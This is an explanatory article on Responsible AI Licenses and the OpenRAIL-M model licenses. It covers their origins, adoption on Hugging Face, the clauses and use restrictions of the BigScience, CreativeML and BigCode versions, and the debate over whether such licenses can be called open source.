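# Responsible AI Licenses and the OpenRAIL-M family of model licenses

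## The RAIL initiative and the spread of its licenses

A Responsible AI License, or RAIL, is a license for an AI model, a dataset, an application or source code that forbids a list of harmful uses, such as spreading disinformation or predicting who will commit a crime. OpenRAILs are RAILs that otherwise let anyone use, modify, sell and redistribute the work, and the M in OpenRAIL-M means the license covers a trained model. A small group of AI researchers and lawyers began promoting these licenses in 2018 and 2019. The licenses became common after 2022, when the makers of the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted them. By June 2025, about 77,000 models on Hugging Face, the main website where developers publish AI models, carried an OpenRAIL tag.

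### Releasing a model or keeping it back

Copyright and related rights let the maker of a program stop others from copying it. A license is the maker's permission to copy and use it, usually on conditions. In *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2022) list the minimum parts of a license: a licensor who holds the rights, a licensee who receives the permission, a description of the property, and the restrictions, which can concern territory, time, payment or conduct. A licensee who breaks the conditions can be sued for breach of contract or infringement of the licensor's rights. The most common open-source licenses, MIT and Apache 2.0, require users to keep the copyright notice but don't restrict what the software is used for.

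The main part of an AI model that a developer licenses is its weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines, copy it, and fine-tune it (train it further) for a new task. The developer has no practical way to take back downloaded copies.

OpenAI at first published only a small version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of deceptive and abusive text. It later offered GPT-3 only through its own cloud service, where it could set terms and cut off customers who broke them. Most university groups have no such service and no lawyers to draft a custom agreement. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) write in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* that these groups often had to choose between publishing with no restrictions and not publishing at all. The researchers interviewed four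 developers who had released projects under RAILs, one of whom said that licensing was "not our expertise, and would have required resources that we didn't have".

Withholding a model has a drawback too. Contractor and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 cost more than $10 million, so most outsiders who cannot get the weights of such a model cannot build their own to check or improve on it.

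### The initiative and its argument

McDuff and colleagues date the first proposal for RAILs to 2018, and the RAIL Initiative's *Announcing the RAIL License Generator* dates the first RAILs to the same year. The RAIL Initiative was created in 2019, according to Contractor's *Responsible AI licenses*, an article on the website of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization. The idea and some early drafts probably came first, and the organization a little later. The RAIL Initiative's *Responsible AI SOURCE CODE License* is marked version 1.0 and dated February 12, 2019, which would fit with drafting in 2018.

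That early license covered code, and its restrictions fell under four headings: surveillance, computer-generated media, health care and crime. Some were very narrow, such as a ban on using the software to predict whether a person would file an insurance claim. The remedies were harsh by the standards of free software. A licensor could disable the program through built-in instructions and publicize the violation on its website for a year. The initiative also offered a companion license for end users, and presented both lists of restrictions as a starting point for the computing community to revise.

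The initiative is a volunteer group. Danish Contractor, a researcher then at IBM, signed the OECD article as the initiative's chair. The 2022 paper also names Daniel McDuff of Microsoft Research, Brent Hecht of Northwestern University and Christopher Hines of the law firm K&L Gates as members, and it lists Julia Haines and Jenny Lee under the initiative's name. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis of Hugging Face wrote the 2022 model licenses with them. In January 2023, the RAIL Initiative's *CALL FOR PARTICIPATION* invited volunteers to join three working groups, on tools, legal questions and public advocacy. Several of the people named here also wrote the main studies of how widely developers use RAILs. Readers can easily check the counts in those studies against Hugging Face's tags, but the interpretation of them as evidence of demand comes from the licenses' advocates.

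*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* circulated from 2020 and appeared at a conference in June 2022. It argues that companies and governments had published dozens of sets of unenforceable AI ethics principles, while legislation was slow and often came from people with little experience of the technology. Developers could instead use contracts immediately to specify what a system must not do. It expects that large companies would mostly comply to avoid litigation, because their lawyers already review the license of every piece of software they adopt.

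To show that this was feasible, Contractor and colleagues turned existing documents into license clauses. The Montreal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI, was the source for a ban on using a system to distribute lies or propaganda. They based other clauses on IBM's FactSheets, which describe the limits of particular models. One model forecast the weather from data on the northeastern United States and did badly elsewhere, so the sample clause barred its use outside that region. An image-captioning model always produced a caption, even for objects absent from its training data, so the sample clause barred its use as a visual aid for visually impaired people. Besides deterring malicious users, a developer may want use restrictions to keep people from relying on a model in settings where it is known to fail.

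In the same paper, Contractor and colleagues acknowledged several limitations of RAILs. Studies of open-source projects had found that permissive licenses attract more contributors. Code under version 3 of the GNU General Public License cannot move to a RAIL, because that license does not let anyone add restrictions. A lone developer would struggle to hold a large corporation to the terms, and licenses that nobody enforces could become another form of ethics washing. They also gave the license of the data format JSON as an example of how not to write a restriction, because it requires that the software "be used for Good, not Evil" and most users can convince themselves that they are not evil.

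### BLOOM, Stable Diffusion and the naming scheme

BigScience was a research collaboration that Hugging Face led from 2021 with support from French public research bodies. It ran the first large test of the idea with BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters that works in 46 languages. The BLOOM license is dated May 19, 2022, and BigScience released the model on July 12 (BigScience 2022). The license restricted the weights and models made from them, but left the source code under ordinary open-source terms.

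Users then kept asking whether BLOOM was open and whether they could redistribute it. They could, but the word RAIL did not tell them so, and Meta had just released models of its own, among them the language model OPT, under licenses that also restricted use but allowed only research. In the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, a post of August 18, 2022, the drafters therefore set out a naming scheme. A license counts as a RAIL if it restricts certain uses and requires everyone who passes the work on to impose at least the same restrictions. Letters show what the restrictions cover:

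| Letter | What the restrictions cover |
|---|---|
| D | Data used to train a model |
| A | An application or service, including remote access to one |
| M | A model, meaning the learned weights and parameters |
| S | Source code |

The letters combine in that order, so a RAIL-MS restricts both a model and its source code. The prefix "Open" means that the work is free of charge and that users may relicense it, or anything they make from it, under any terms that keep the use restrictions. The initiative states that OpenRAILs fall outside the standard definition of "open source", and the drafters did not intend the prefix to mean that.

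BigScience's general version, the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, bears the same date. In the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the drafters explained that they had changed little in the BLOOM text beyond widening it to other kinds of model. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) followed four days later as the license for Stable Diffusion, which the company Stability AI released with the research group CompVis. This license adapted the BLOOM license for image generators and reached far more people than the original had.

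Muñoz Ferrandis (2023), in *Responsible AI Licenses*, later interpreted these licenses in a way that relies less on courts than the 2022 paper does. In this interpretation, developers use licenses to signal what they expect of others. Programmers who choose the GNU license signal that they expect improvements to be shared with the community, and most of the industry respects that without a lawsuit. Use restrictions that pass from license to license might eventually become a similar norm. This hope is reasonable, though open-source norms had decades to develop and a handful of standard texts to build on.

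### How many models carry a RAIL

McDuff and colleagues counted licenses on Hugging Face through January 2024. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) repeated the count on 1.7 million models, of which almost 650,000 had a license. The Critical Science Reading Group's *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025) includes a separate tally of Hugging Face's license tags.

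| Date | Models under RAILs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% of licensed models |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% of licensed models |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% of 174,163 licensed models |
| May 2025 | about 78,600 (calculated from the share) | 12.1% of almost 650,000 licensed models |
| June 2025 | 77,022 | 4.3% of all 1,785,408 models, licensed or not |

The number of RAIL models nearly doubled between January 2024 and May 2025, but their share halved because the site grew so fast. The site gained roughly 476,000 licensed models in that time, of which roughly 37,000, or about one in thirteen, were RAIL models. Open-source licenses covered 61.5% of licensed models in May 2025. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 of "increasing adoption", which is accurate for the number of RAIL models but misleading about their share.

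Much of the early growth in RAILs came from Stable Diffusion and its derivatives. Text-to-image models were the most common type under RAILs in January 2024, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion, and they attribute the overall growth to a few prominent projects and their derivatives. Someone who fine-tunes Stable Diffusion and publishes the result has to keep its use restrictions. A large part of the total therefore comes from people who followed the terms they received or just copied the tag, so it is a poor measure of how many developers weighed the options and preferred a RAIL. Tag counts from June 2025 are consistent with this, with 28,613 models under the CreativeML tag and 37,240 under a generic OpenRAIL tag, compared with 1,714 under the general BigScience license. In January 2024, RAILs ranked second by number of models but fourth by downloads, behind Apache,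 MIT and Creative Commons.

These figures leave out some important models with use restrictions. Meta's Llama 2 license forbids many of the same uses, but it is not an OpenRAIL license because it also requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to seek a separate license. McDuff and colleagues counted the 3,566 models under the Llama 2 license separately in 2024. Their 2025 total is close to the number of OpenRAIL tags, so it probably omits Llama and Google's Gemma as well. If so, the share of models under some kind of use restriction is higher than 12.1%.

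### A license generator and an IEEE standard

As more developers wrote their own versions, the restrictions began to diverge. In a 2024 study, McDuff and colleagues compared 77 clauses from seven licenses and found 22 distinct restrictions among them. No two licenses had exactly the same set. The researchers worried that users would lose track of what they could do with each model. But they also thought that a medical model or a robot needs restrictions that a chatbot does not, so they proposed "standardized customization", in which developers pick clauses from a common set.

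The initiative's license generator, online since March 2024, works on that principle. A developer chooses a type of license (open, research-only or a more restrictive RAIL) and specifies whether it covers a model, source code or an application. Ten restrictions are mandatory and 15 more are optional. Each finished license has a unique identifier, so that software could one day trace which restrictions apply to a project that combines several models.

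In the tool's first 14 months, people generated 308 licenses, not counting obvious tests. Research-only licenses were the most popular type, and about half of the users customized the clauses. More than half of the licenses covered models, and nearly half covered source code, which earlier RAILs had seldom done in practice. AMD's video generator Hummingbird and Roblox's 3D model Cube were among the projects that used the tool. McDuff and colleagues had barely advertised it, so they take this uptake as a sign of demand for tailored licenses. But some 78,000 models have RAIL licenses, so most developers evidently use a ready-made text.

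The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that issues technical standards, began work on responsible AI licensing in September 2019 and finished five years later. IEEE lists the result as 2840-2024, Standard for Responsible AI Licensing. The AI Standards Hub's *Standard For Responsible AI Licensing* (2024) gives the publication date as November 12, 2024, while a reseller's listing, mystandards.biz's *IEEE Standard for Responsible AI Licensing* (2025), gives May 2, 2025 and marks the standard as active. The earlier date may be that of IEEE's approval. The 19-page document sets out what a responsible AI license should address, including a system's capabilities, the consequences of its use and its areas of application. It prescribes no wording, so two conforming licenses can forbid different things.

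### Developers who changed their terms

Some well-known developers have moved away from use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues reported in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek attached them to its V3 model, then released its reasoning model R1 under the MIT license, which has none. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, also removed them from Dolma, its dataset for training language models, by replacing its own ImpACT license with an open data license. According to McDuff and colleagues, this change allowed the institute to release its OLMo models, which it had trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0.

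Stability AI's case is less clear. McDuff and colleagues write that Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL to an open-source license and back. But the *BigScience Open RAIL-M2 License* entry in ScanCode LicenseDB, a license catalogue, points to a file in Stability AI's repository that contains another RAIL, the CreativeML Open RAIL++-M, dated November 24, 2022, three months after the first license. The file is named LICENSE-MODEL, which suggests that the code had a separate license. If that license was permissive, it could explain the reported switch.

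Some other developers never used such terms. As of May 2025, the French company Mistral, IBM with its Granite models and Alibaba with Qwen had released prominent model families under open-source licenses. Meta, Google, Tencent and the makers of Falcon kept use restrictions in some form. The French government's center for digital regulation, PEReN, has said it prefers very open models whose licenses still prohibit unethical use.

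McDuff and colleagues attribute the wavering to uncertainty about clauses that are untested in court and not fully standardized. They infer this from the pattern of releases, but a developer might equally drop restrictions to win users. Microsoft avoids the problem with its Phi models by licensing the weights as open source and putting nonbinding advice on lawful and high-risk uses in the documentation.

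## What an OpenRAIL-M license permits, forbids and passes on

The RAIL Initiative's copy of the BigScience OpenRAIL-M is five pages long, with 12 numbered paragraphs followed by 13 use restrictions in Attachment A. The paragraphs on rights and liability resemble those of Apache 2.0. The license differs from Apache 2.0 in its definitions, pass-on requirement, update clause and use restrictions, all of which later versions changed to some degree.

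### Rights and definitions

Paragraph 2 gives every user a worldwide, perpetual, irrevocable, royalty-free copyright license to copy, display, sublicense and distribute the model and anything they make from it. Paragraph 3 adds a patent license to make, use and sell the model. The patent license ends for any user who sues someone for patent infringement over the model. Both grants apply equally to commercial and noncommercial users. They also cover the accompanying code and documentation, which are exempt from the use restrictions. The license grants no rights in the training data.

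The restrictions apply to the model and its derivatives, which the license defines broadly. A derivative can be a fine-tuned copy, or a separate model that someone creates by transferring patterns from the original's weights, activations or outputs in order to make the new model perform similarly. The license gives the examples of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, and training on synthetic data that the original generated. A developer who has never downloaded the weights can therefore create a derivative by training a model on text collected from a hosted copy. A program that learns from the model's output how to detect machine-written text probably falls outside the definition, because it isn't meant to perform like the model.

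"Distribution" also has a broad meaning that includes offering the model as a hosted service through a website or an API (an interface through which customers' programs send requests to a model on someone else's servers). Under the ordinary GNU General Public License, a company can run modified software on its own servers without passing any terms on to the people who use it.

### The pass-on requirement

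Anyone may redistribute the model or a derivative under their own terms if they meet the conditions in paragraph 4. They must give recipients a copy of the license, mark the files they changed, and keep the existing copyright and patent notices. Paragraph 4a, the core of the pass-on requirement, also obliges them to include the use restrictions as an "enforceable provision" in any contract or license they use, and to notify their users of the restrictions. Under paragraph 5, they must also require all their users to comply with the restrictions.

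The RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* compares this to copyleft, the rule in GNU licenses that modified versions must stay under the same license. OpenRAIL-M is less strict, since the new license must include only the original restrictions and can otherwise be closed.

In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell found a gap in these two paragraphs. Redistributors have to make the restrictions enforceable, but the text doesn't make clear whether they must enforce them or who else may. Mitchell imagines that BigScience publishes a model, a second company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass him online. He couldn't tell from the text whether he or BigScience could sue the harasser, or whether the second company had to. He also wanted paragraph 5 to require that users "agree to" comply, because lawyers take the word "agree" as a sign of a contract.

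Luis Villa, a lawyer who later helped write BigCode's version of the license, discussed the same clause in an article on the website of the software company Sonar. He thought it was reasonable to bind all users but hard to draft a clause that would hold up across so many kinds of interfaces and legal systems.

### Outputs and updates

Under paragraph 6, the licensor claims no rights in what the model generates. Users are accountable for their outputs and for later uses of them, and no use of an output may break the license. The *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide* from SK Telecom, a Korean telecom company, states that users own the copyright in images they generate. That goes further than the license, which only gives up the licensor's own claims. BigCode warns users of its version of the license that other people may hold rights in the outputs, for instance when a coding model reproduces code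 from an existing project.

Paragraph 7 has no counterpart in ordinary open-source licenses. The licensor reserves the right to restrict uses that violate the license "remotely or otherwise", to update the model electronically, and to modify its outputs through updates. Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. The remote powers are mostly theoretical for downloaded weights. BigCode's license keeps the power to restrict, but BigCode explains that its model has no built-in mechanism for this, and that remote restriction is possible where the model runs behind an API and someone can revoke the access key.

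### The 13 restrictions in Attachment A

The restrictions differ in what a user has to do, or intend, to break them.

| Kind | Forbidden use | What makes it a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Illegality | (a) Violating any applicable law | The result |
| Harm to people | (b) Exploiting or harming minors | Intent |
| Harm to people | (f) Defaming, disparaging or harassing others | The act itself |
| Harm to people | (j) Exploiting a group's vulnerabilities, such as age, to distort a member's behavior | Intent, plus actual or likely harm |
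| Deception | (c) Spreading verifiably false information in order to harm others | Intent |
| Deception | (e) Putting out content without disclosing that a machine generated it | The act itself |
| Deception | (g) Impersonating people without their consent | The act itself |
| Privacy | (d) Generating or spreading personal information that can be used to harm someone | The risk of harm |
| Discrimination | (i) Discriminating against or harming people over their social behavior or personality | Intent or effect |
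| Discrimination | (k) Discriminating on legally protected characteristics | Intent or effect |
| Decisions about people | (h) Fully automated decisions that damage someone's legal rights or create binding obligations | The effect |
| Decisions about people | (m) Producing information for justice, policing, immigration or asylum processes | The field of use |
| Medicine | (l) Giving medical advice or interpreting medical results | The field of use |

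A restriction based on intent is easy for an honest user to follow but hard for anyone else to check. Outsiders can more easily check a restriction based on effect, but an honest user can break it without knowing. For example, a lender that uses a model to sort loan applications breaks restriction (k) if the results disadvantage a protected group, even if it did not intend to discriminate. The lender may not find out until somebody analyzes the decisions.

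The two field-of-use restrictions apply regardless of intent or effect. Restriction (l) covers even a hospital that has a doctor check every answer. Restriction (m) gives crime prediction as an example, but its wording would also cover a legal aid group that uses a model to draft an asylum seeker's statement. The breadth is partly deliberate, since the RAIL Initiative meant the list to cover technical limits as well as bad intentions.

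A user whose harmless project falls under a restriction can ask the licensor for an exception, and the RAIL Initiative encourages licensors to be flexible. This is practical for a model with one known owner but much less so for a derivative of a derivative, because the last publisher in the chain cannot waive restrictions that the first one imposed.

GitLab's *RAIL-M is an imperfectly good start for AI model licenses* (2023) approved of the license's aims but raised a different problem: the text has no rule for conflicts between its restrictions and new AI legislation. Direct conflicts should be rare, since a law would have to require something the license forbids. A statute and a license are more likely to overlap, each setting its own test for the same conduct. GitLab also repeated Mitchell and Villa's worry that some requirements are too vague to comply with.

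### A company that sells access to a fine-tuned model

If a company downloads a language model under the BigScience OpenRAIL-M, fine-tunes it on its own support records, and sells access through an API, paragraphs 4 and 5 of the license apply even though customers never receive the weights. This is because the fine-tuned model is a derivative and the API counts as distribution. The RAIL Initiative discusses a very similar case involving a commercial chatbot.

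The company's terms of service must include all 13 restrictions in a form it can enforce against customers. A general promise to use the service responsibly wouldn't be enough. The company must tell customers that the model is subject to paragraph 5 and should give them a copy of the license. Some customers will build their own products on the API, so the company should also require them to impose the restrictions on their users.

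A developer that adapts the model can charge any price for it, by subscription or per request, and owes BigScience no royalties. It can keep its weights and training data private and add further restrictions. Under paragraph 11 it may also sell support or a warranty, but only at its own risk, and it must cover the original contributors against any resulting claims.

A clinic that signed up for the service could not use it to interpret blood tests, and a police force could not use it to flag likely fraudsters. A retailer could publish product descriptions written by the model, but would have to disclose that they were machine-generated. Any customer could sell the model's outputs. But a customer who trained a similar chatbot on those outputs would be making another derivative, and the same restrictions would bind the new chatbot and its users.

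If the original licensor released a new version of the model, the company would have to make reasonable efforts to switch to it. That could mean repeating the fine-tuning and all the testing that followed.

### How later versions changed the text

The Stable Diffusion license from CompVis and its successor, the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License* (2022), closely follow the BigScience wording. The next major version came from BigCode, a research collaboration that Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow organized to build a coding model, StarCoder. OECD's *BigCode OpenRAIL-M License Agreement* calls this version the latest RAIL as of May 4, 2023.

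| Provision | BigScience OpenRAIL-M | CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | CreativeML OpenRAIL++-M | BigCode OpenRAIL-M v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of restrictions | 13 | 11 | 11 | 14 |
| Disclosure of machine-generated content | Required in any context | Not required | Not required | Required in public contexts |
| Impersonation | Banned without consent | Not listed | Not listed | Banned for purposes of deception |
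| Malware | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Banned |
| Discrimination | Intent or effect | Intent or effect | Intent or effect | Intent only |
| Medical advice | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned as a substitute for professional advice |
| Justice, policing, immigration, asylum | Generating information for them banned | Same | Same | Fully automated decisions banned |
| Licensor may update the model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
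| User must try to run the latest version | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Restrictions to pass on | The same | The same | The same | The same or similar |
| Documentation must travel with the model | No | No | No | Yes |

The RAIL Initiative's only explanation for the two restrictions missing from the CreativeML license is that the license was meant for text-to-image models. A disclosure rule would have been awkward for artists who work with generated images. Omitting the impersonation ban is stranger, because the BigScience text gives deepfakes as its example of impersonation, and image generators are well suited to making them. The CreativeML license still forbids deepfakes made to defame someone, but not harmless parodies.

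BigScience put the update clause in the original BLOOM license. In his Sonar article, Villa called it in some ways the most radical clause in the text. He expected many companies to object to it more than to the ethical restrictions, because it gives an outsider control over their running systems. He also pointed out that the license doesn't settle what happens when a company has added a function that the licensor's next update deliberately blocks.

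The RAIL Initiative later explained that the drafters had in mind critical failures that would require users to switch quickly to a repaired model. It acknowledged that people could read the clause as requiring them to pay for every new version, even a worse one. In a video listed by Class Central as *The New AI Model Licenses Have a Legal Loophole*, Yannic Kilcher, who publishes videos about machine learning, introduced OpenRAIL++ as a fix for a flaw in the licenses. According to the RAIL Initiative, his template's main change was to delete part of paragraph 7. The template left the restrictions blank, and the CreativeML version filled in the same 11 as before.

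BigCode removed the update clause in two steps. Its interim *CodeML Open RAIL-M v0.1 License* (December 2022) dropped the user's duty to keep up with updates but kept the licensor's power to update the model. Version 1 dropped that power too.

There is a case for keeping such a power. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) proposes licenses that would let developers impose new restrictions later, and notes that a RAIL allows this only if the licensor amends the license. According to the abstract reproduced by Digital Scholarship, developers should be able to make users install the newest version, accept new restrictions or stop using a model, so that fixes for bias or adversarial attacks reach copies already in use. Under the two later licenses in the table, a licensor who finds a dangerous flaw can release a fixed model but cannot require anyone to install it.

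The BLOOM license requires users to disclose that text is machine-generated. When yjernite invited comments on the license on behalf of BigScience, in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License* on Hugging Face, a researcher posting as murawaki replied that this rule threatened an entire field, linguistic steganography. The technique hides secret messages inside ordinary-looking text and might one day help people evade censorship, but it fails if the text is labeled as machine-written. BigScience thanked the researcher and promised to discuss the point.

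BigCode's interim license narrowed the rule from "any context" to "any public context". The complaint may not have prompted this change, since BigCode's page *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1* lists four changes from the BigScience text and omits this one. The new wording would only partly address the complaint, because it allows a hidden message in a private email but still forbids one in an unlabeled public post.

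OECD's *Using BigCode Open & Responsible AI License* (2023) reports that corporate lawyers might struggle to match the license's restrictions with wording already in their contracts, and that companies might have to rewrite some contracts to pass on the exact list of restrictions. BigCode tested clauses against commercial contracts to find these problems. Version 1 of the license therefore accepts "similar" restrictions that accomplish the same purpose. BigCode gives the example of a company that puts the restrictions in its product documentation and contractually requires customers to follow it.

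This flexibility could let the restrictions weaken a little with each rewording. To limit that risk, the license makes the original Attachment A the standard for every new version and requires that each recipient get a copy of the original license.

In exchange, redistributors took on a new duty to pass on the model's documentation, usually a model card that describes its performance and limits. Anyone who shares a modified version must document the changes to the same standard or better. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023) counts this among the license's most important requirements, alongside the restrictions. The OECD page adds that such documentation could help companies meet the requirements expected in the EU's AI Act.

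BigCode's list of core modifications mentions only the malware ban for Attachment A, but the license changes much more of the wording. It now forbids defamation only if it is intentional, spreading personal information only if the purpose is harm, and discrimination under both clauses only if the use is "intended to" discriminate. The lender with the accidentally biased model would no longer break the discrimination clauses, though it would still break restriction (a) wherever the law forbids discriminatory effects. The clinic could have the model draft interpretations for a doctor to review. A police force could apparently use it to rank suspects if an officer made the decision, even though crime prediction was the BigScience text's own example of a forbidden use. BigCode gives no reason for these changes.

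Two other changes make the license stricter. BigCode's definition of a modified model no longer requires the new model to perform similarly to the original, so a detector trained on StarCoder's outputs would seem to count as a modified model. Compliance with Attachment A also became a condition of the copyright and patent grants, which are no longer "irrevocable". The license now describes itself as a contract as well as a license.

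The license for the software project ccBT (2025) follows BigCode's only in part. The project used the RAIL Initiative's generator to produce a closed RAIL, which forbids redistribution and so isn't an OpenRAIL. Its health clauses, like BigCode's, allow medical advice under human supervision. But the license again lets the licensor update the software electronically, though users don't have to keep up with the updates, and it again broadly bans uses in law enforcement, explicitly including crime prediction.

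## Whether a license with use restrictions can be called open

Even the narrower restrictions in BigCode's license rule out some purposes, and under the two standard definitions a single forbidden purpose is enough to disqualify a license. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit organization, maintains the Open Source Definition, a list of ten criteria, and approves licenses that meet it. The older Free Software Foundation (FSF) uses a list of four freedoms. An FAQ from the Open Source Initiative notes that the two lists lead to the same result in practice. The argument that OpenRAIL-M fails both is short:

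1. An open-source license cannot discriminate against persons or groups (criterion 5) or restrict use in a specific field of endeavor (criterion 6).
2. A free-software license must let people run the program for any purpose, which the FSF calls freedom 0.
3. Attachment A forbids certain purposes.
4. So an OpenRAIL-M license is neither open source nor free software.

The BigScience text plainly conflicts with criterion 6, since it bans medical advice and information for law enforcement whatever the user's intent. It is less clear that OpenRAIL-M discriminates against persons, as Meta's Llama licenses do. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative objects that newer versions exclude people in the European Union altogether. An OpenRAIL-M license has the same terms for everyone, and even a police department could use the model to translate its staff newsletter.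 But a license has to meet all ten criteria, so failing one is enough to disqualify it.

The drafters accept this conclusion. BigCode tells users that its license is not open source under OSI's definition because it restricts use. The RAIL Initiative published a table comparing OpenRAILs with Apache 2.0, MIT and the GNU Affero license. The table uses OSI's definition as its reference point and lists use restrictions only for the RAILs.

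### What OSI has decided

OSI asks people to reserve the term "open source" for licenses it has approved. Its page on a 2023 webinar with the drafters, *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, mentions no application for approval of an OpenRAIL license and no ruling on one. The drafters had little reason to apply, given what they say about their own licenses. OpenRAIL-M is therefore unapproved, but nothing on that page supports calling it rejected. OSI makes the same distinction for CC0, a public domain dedication that Creative Commons submitted in 2012 and withdrew when the reviewers could not agree. OSI's FAQ says that CC0 "was not explicitly rejected".

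In *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, a post on Llama 2, the Open Source Initiative objected both to the license's limit on commercial use by some companies and to its list of prohibited purposes. OpenRAIL-M has no such commercial limit, but it also prohibits certain uses, so the second objection applies to it.

In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of a separate Open Source AI Definition, which requires that people be able to use an AI system for any purpose "without having to ask for permission". OSI applies the same requirements to a whole system, a model or a set of weights, so a license that covers only the weights, as OpenRAIL-M does, must still allow use for any purpose to meet the definition.

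### A law-abiding user, a hospital and a police force

Restriction (a) in Attachment A, which forbids using the model to break any applicable law, also fails the definition. Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* allows a license to remind users of export controls and of their duty to obey the law, but not to incorporate such controls itself. Once a license incorporates a law, a user who breaks that law also breaches the license, and the developer gains a claim over conduct the state may never have wanted to pursue. In its post on Llama 2, OSI asks what happens where laws conflict or are unjust. For example, a journalist who used BLOOM to draft an article that the local censor had banned would violate the license as well as the law.

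A hospital that wants a diagnostic aid can adopt open-source software without asking the developer, although it must still follow the rules on medical devices. Under the BigScience license, it would need an exception from the licensor. BigCode's version would allow the use if a doctor made the diagnosis, but it would still fail criterion 6 because it restricts use in medicine. OSI defends the criterion by arguing that nobody can know beforehand what a technology will be good for. It gives the example of the Linux kernel, which became popular in medical devices, airplanes and rockets because no license term prevented those uses. The example is relevant to OpenRAIL-M because the drafters included some restrictions to reflect the technical limits of models in 2022. The ban would still apply to a much better model that was fine-tuned from BLOOM and tested on medical data.

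The police force is a harder case because many people would like to deny it crime prediction software. Bruce Perens, who drafted the Open Source Definition, describes a precedent in a commentary hosted by Biblioweb. The University of California, Berkeley, once released an electronics design program under a license that barred the South African police from using it. Perens calls the sentiment laudable under apartheid, but the restriction remained after apartheid ended, and everyone who modified the program had to keep it. He adds that software must be equally usable in an abortion clinic and by an anti-abortion organization. Restriction (m) targets an activity instead of one country's police, so it should stay relevant longer than Berkeley's ban. But the requirement to pass it on has no expiry date, so it could also remain in force after the reasons for it are gone.

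### Why refuse restrictions that most people support

Meshed Insights' *No To "No Hacking" Clauses* (2017) argues that licenses should not ban even the use of software to commit crimes, mainly because of the effect on honest users. Open-source licenses give permission in advance, so a programmer at a company can use the code without checking with anyone. With a subjective restriction, the programmer has to ask a manager what it covers, and the manager will probably ask a lawyer. Some of the delay and doubt remains even if the lawyer approves the use.

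Richard Stallman, who founded the FSF, is more worried about many developers each adding their own restrictions. *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* describes an operating system in which some programs may not be used to process meat, others ban only pork, and one bans spinach. Before each task, a user would have to check the licenses of hundreds of components. Stallman expects that most people would give up and use proprietary systems. He also doubts that courts would enforce such terms, and thinks the terms would be wrong even if courts did, because a toolmaker should not have power over what others do with the tool. He compares them to conditions on what the buyer of a pen may write with it.

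How much the worry about accumulating restrictions applies to AI depends on how people build with models. Someone who runs one image generator has one list of restrictions to read, but developers also merge models and chain them together. In his article for Sonar, Villa asked whether they could combine models whose appendices differ. McDuff and colleagues found 22 distinct restrictions in just seven licenses, which suggests that Stallman's scenario is more plausible than the spinach example makes it sound. The license generator reduces the problem by offering a common set of clauses, though most of them are optional.

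OSI's FAQ says that giving everyone freedom "means giving evil people freedom, too". Civil Software Licenses, a project that promotes use restrictions, replies that a license should restrict actions, since few people are simply good or evil. That is a fair reply to the FAQ, and OpenRAIL-M does mostly forbid actions. But it doesn't answer the objection based on criterion 6, which concerns activities rather than people.

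The Conversation's *A way to freely share technology and stop it being misused* compares OpenRAILs to the limits on free speech. Societies that value free speech still restrict harmful falsehoods and hateful expression, and the developers of the technology behind deepfakes probably did not want people to make nonconsensual pornography with it. One weakness of the comparison is that legislatures and courts set the limits on speech, while whoever trains a model writes its Attachment A. In its FAQ, BigCode responds to the question of why it should decide what is appropriate by saying that people who make something should do what they can to prevent harm from it. This principle justifies caution about one's own work more easily than it justifies imposing restrictions on strangers who use a model several derivatives later.

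### Whether a definition made for software suits models

More broadly, the drafters reply that AI may need a different idea of openness. Three of them, McDuff, Contractor and Jenny Lee, discussed this with Villa at the 2023 webinar. The announced topics included whether the existing definition was adequate for AI and whether the different properties of data, models, code and applications called for a new form of licensing. According to the Open Source Initiative, the Cambridge Analytica scandal helped inspire RAILs, which were intended as a way for the AI community to regulate itself.

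Alek Tarkowski, strategy director of the think tank Open Future, went further in *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, a guest post on OSI's blog. He thought that whether RAILs met the current definition mattered less than whether the open movement should revise it and accept responsible licensing as "a flavor of open". He pointed to photographs that people had shared under open licenses and that others had then put into datasets for training face recognition. The people who shared them had complied with every norm of openness, but those norms did not address this use.

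The Open Source Initiative (OSI) declined to revise the rule. It stated in draft 0.0.5 of its AI definition that ethical and responsible use was out of scope and belonged in a separate conversation that included government regulation. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software projects, criticized the finished definition as too lenient, accusing OSI of leaving out a requirement because no existing AI system could meet it. This call for a stricter definition does not support the license drafters.

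Nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads source code, so there are good reasons to ask what else a developer has to publish before others can study and modify the model. But this difference from software doesn't show that a hospital should need permission to run a model. The case for use restrictions has to rest on the claim that general-purpose models make serious harm so much easier than ordinary programs do that their developers should keep some say over their use. People can accept that claim and still agree with OSI that a license with such restrictions needs another name.

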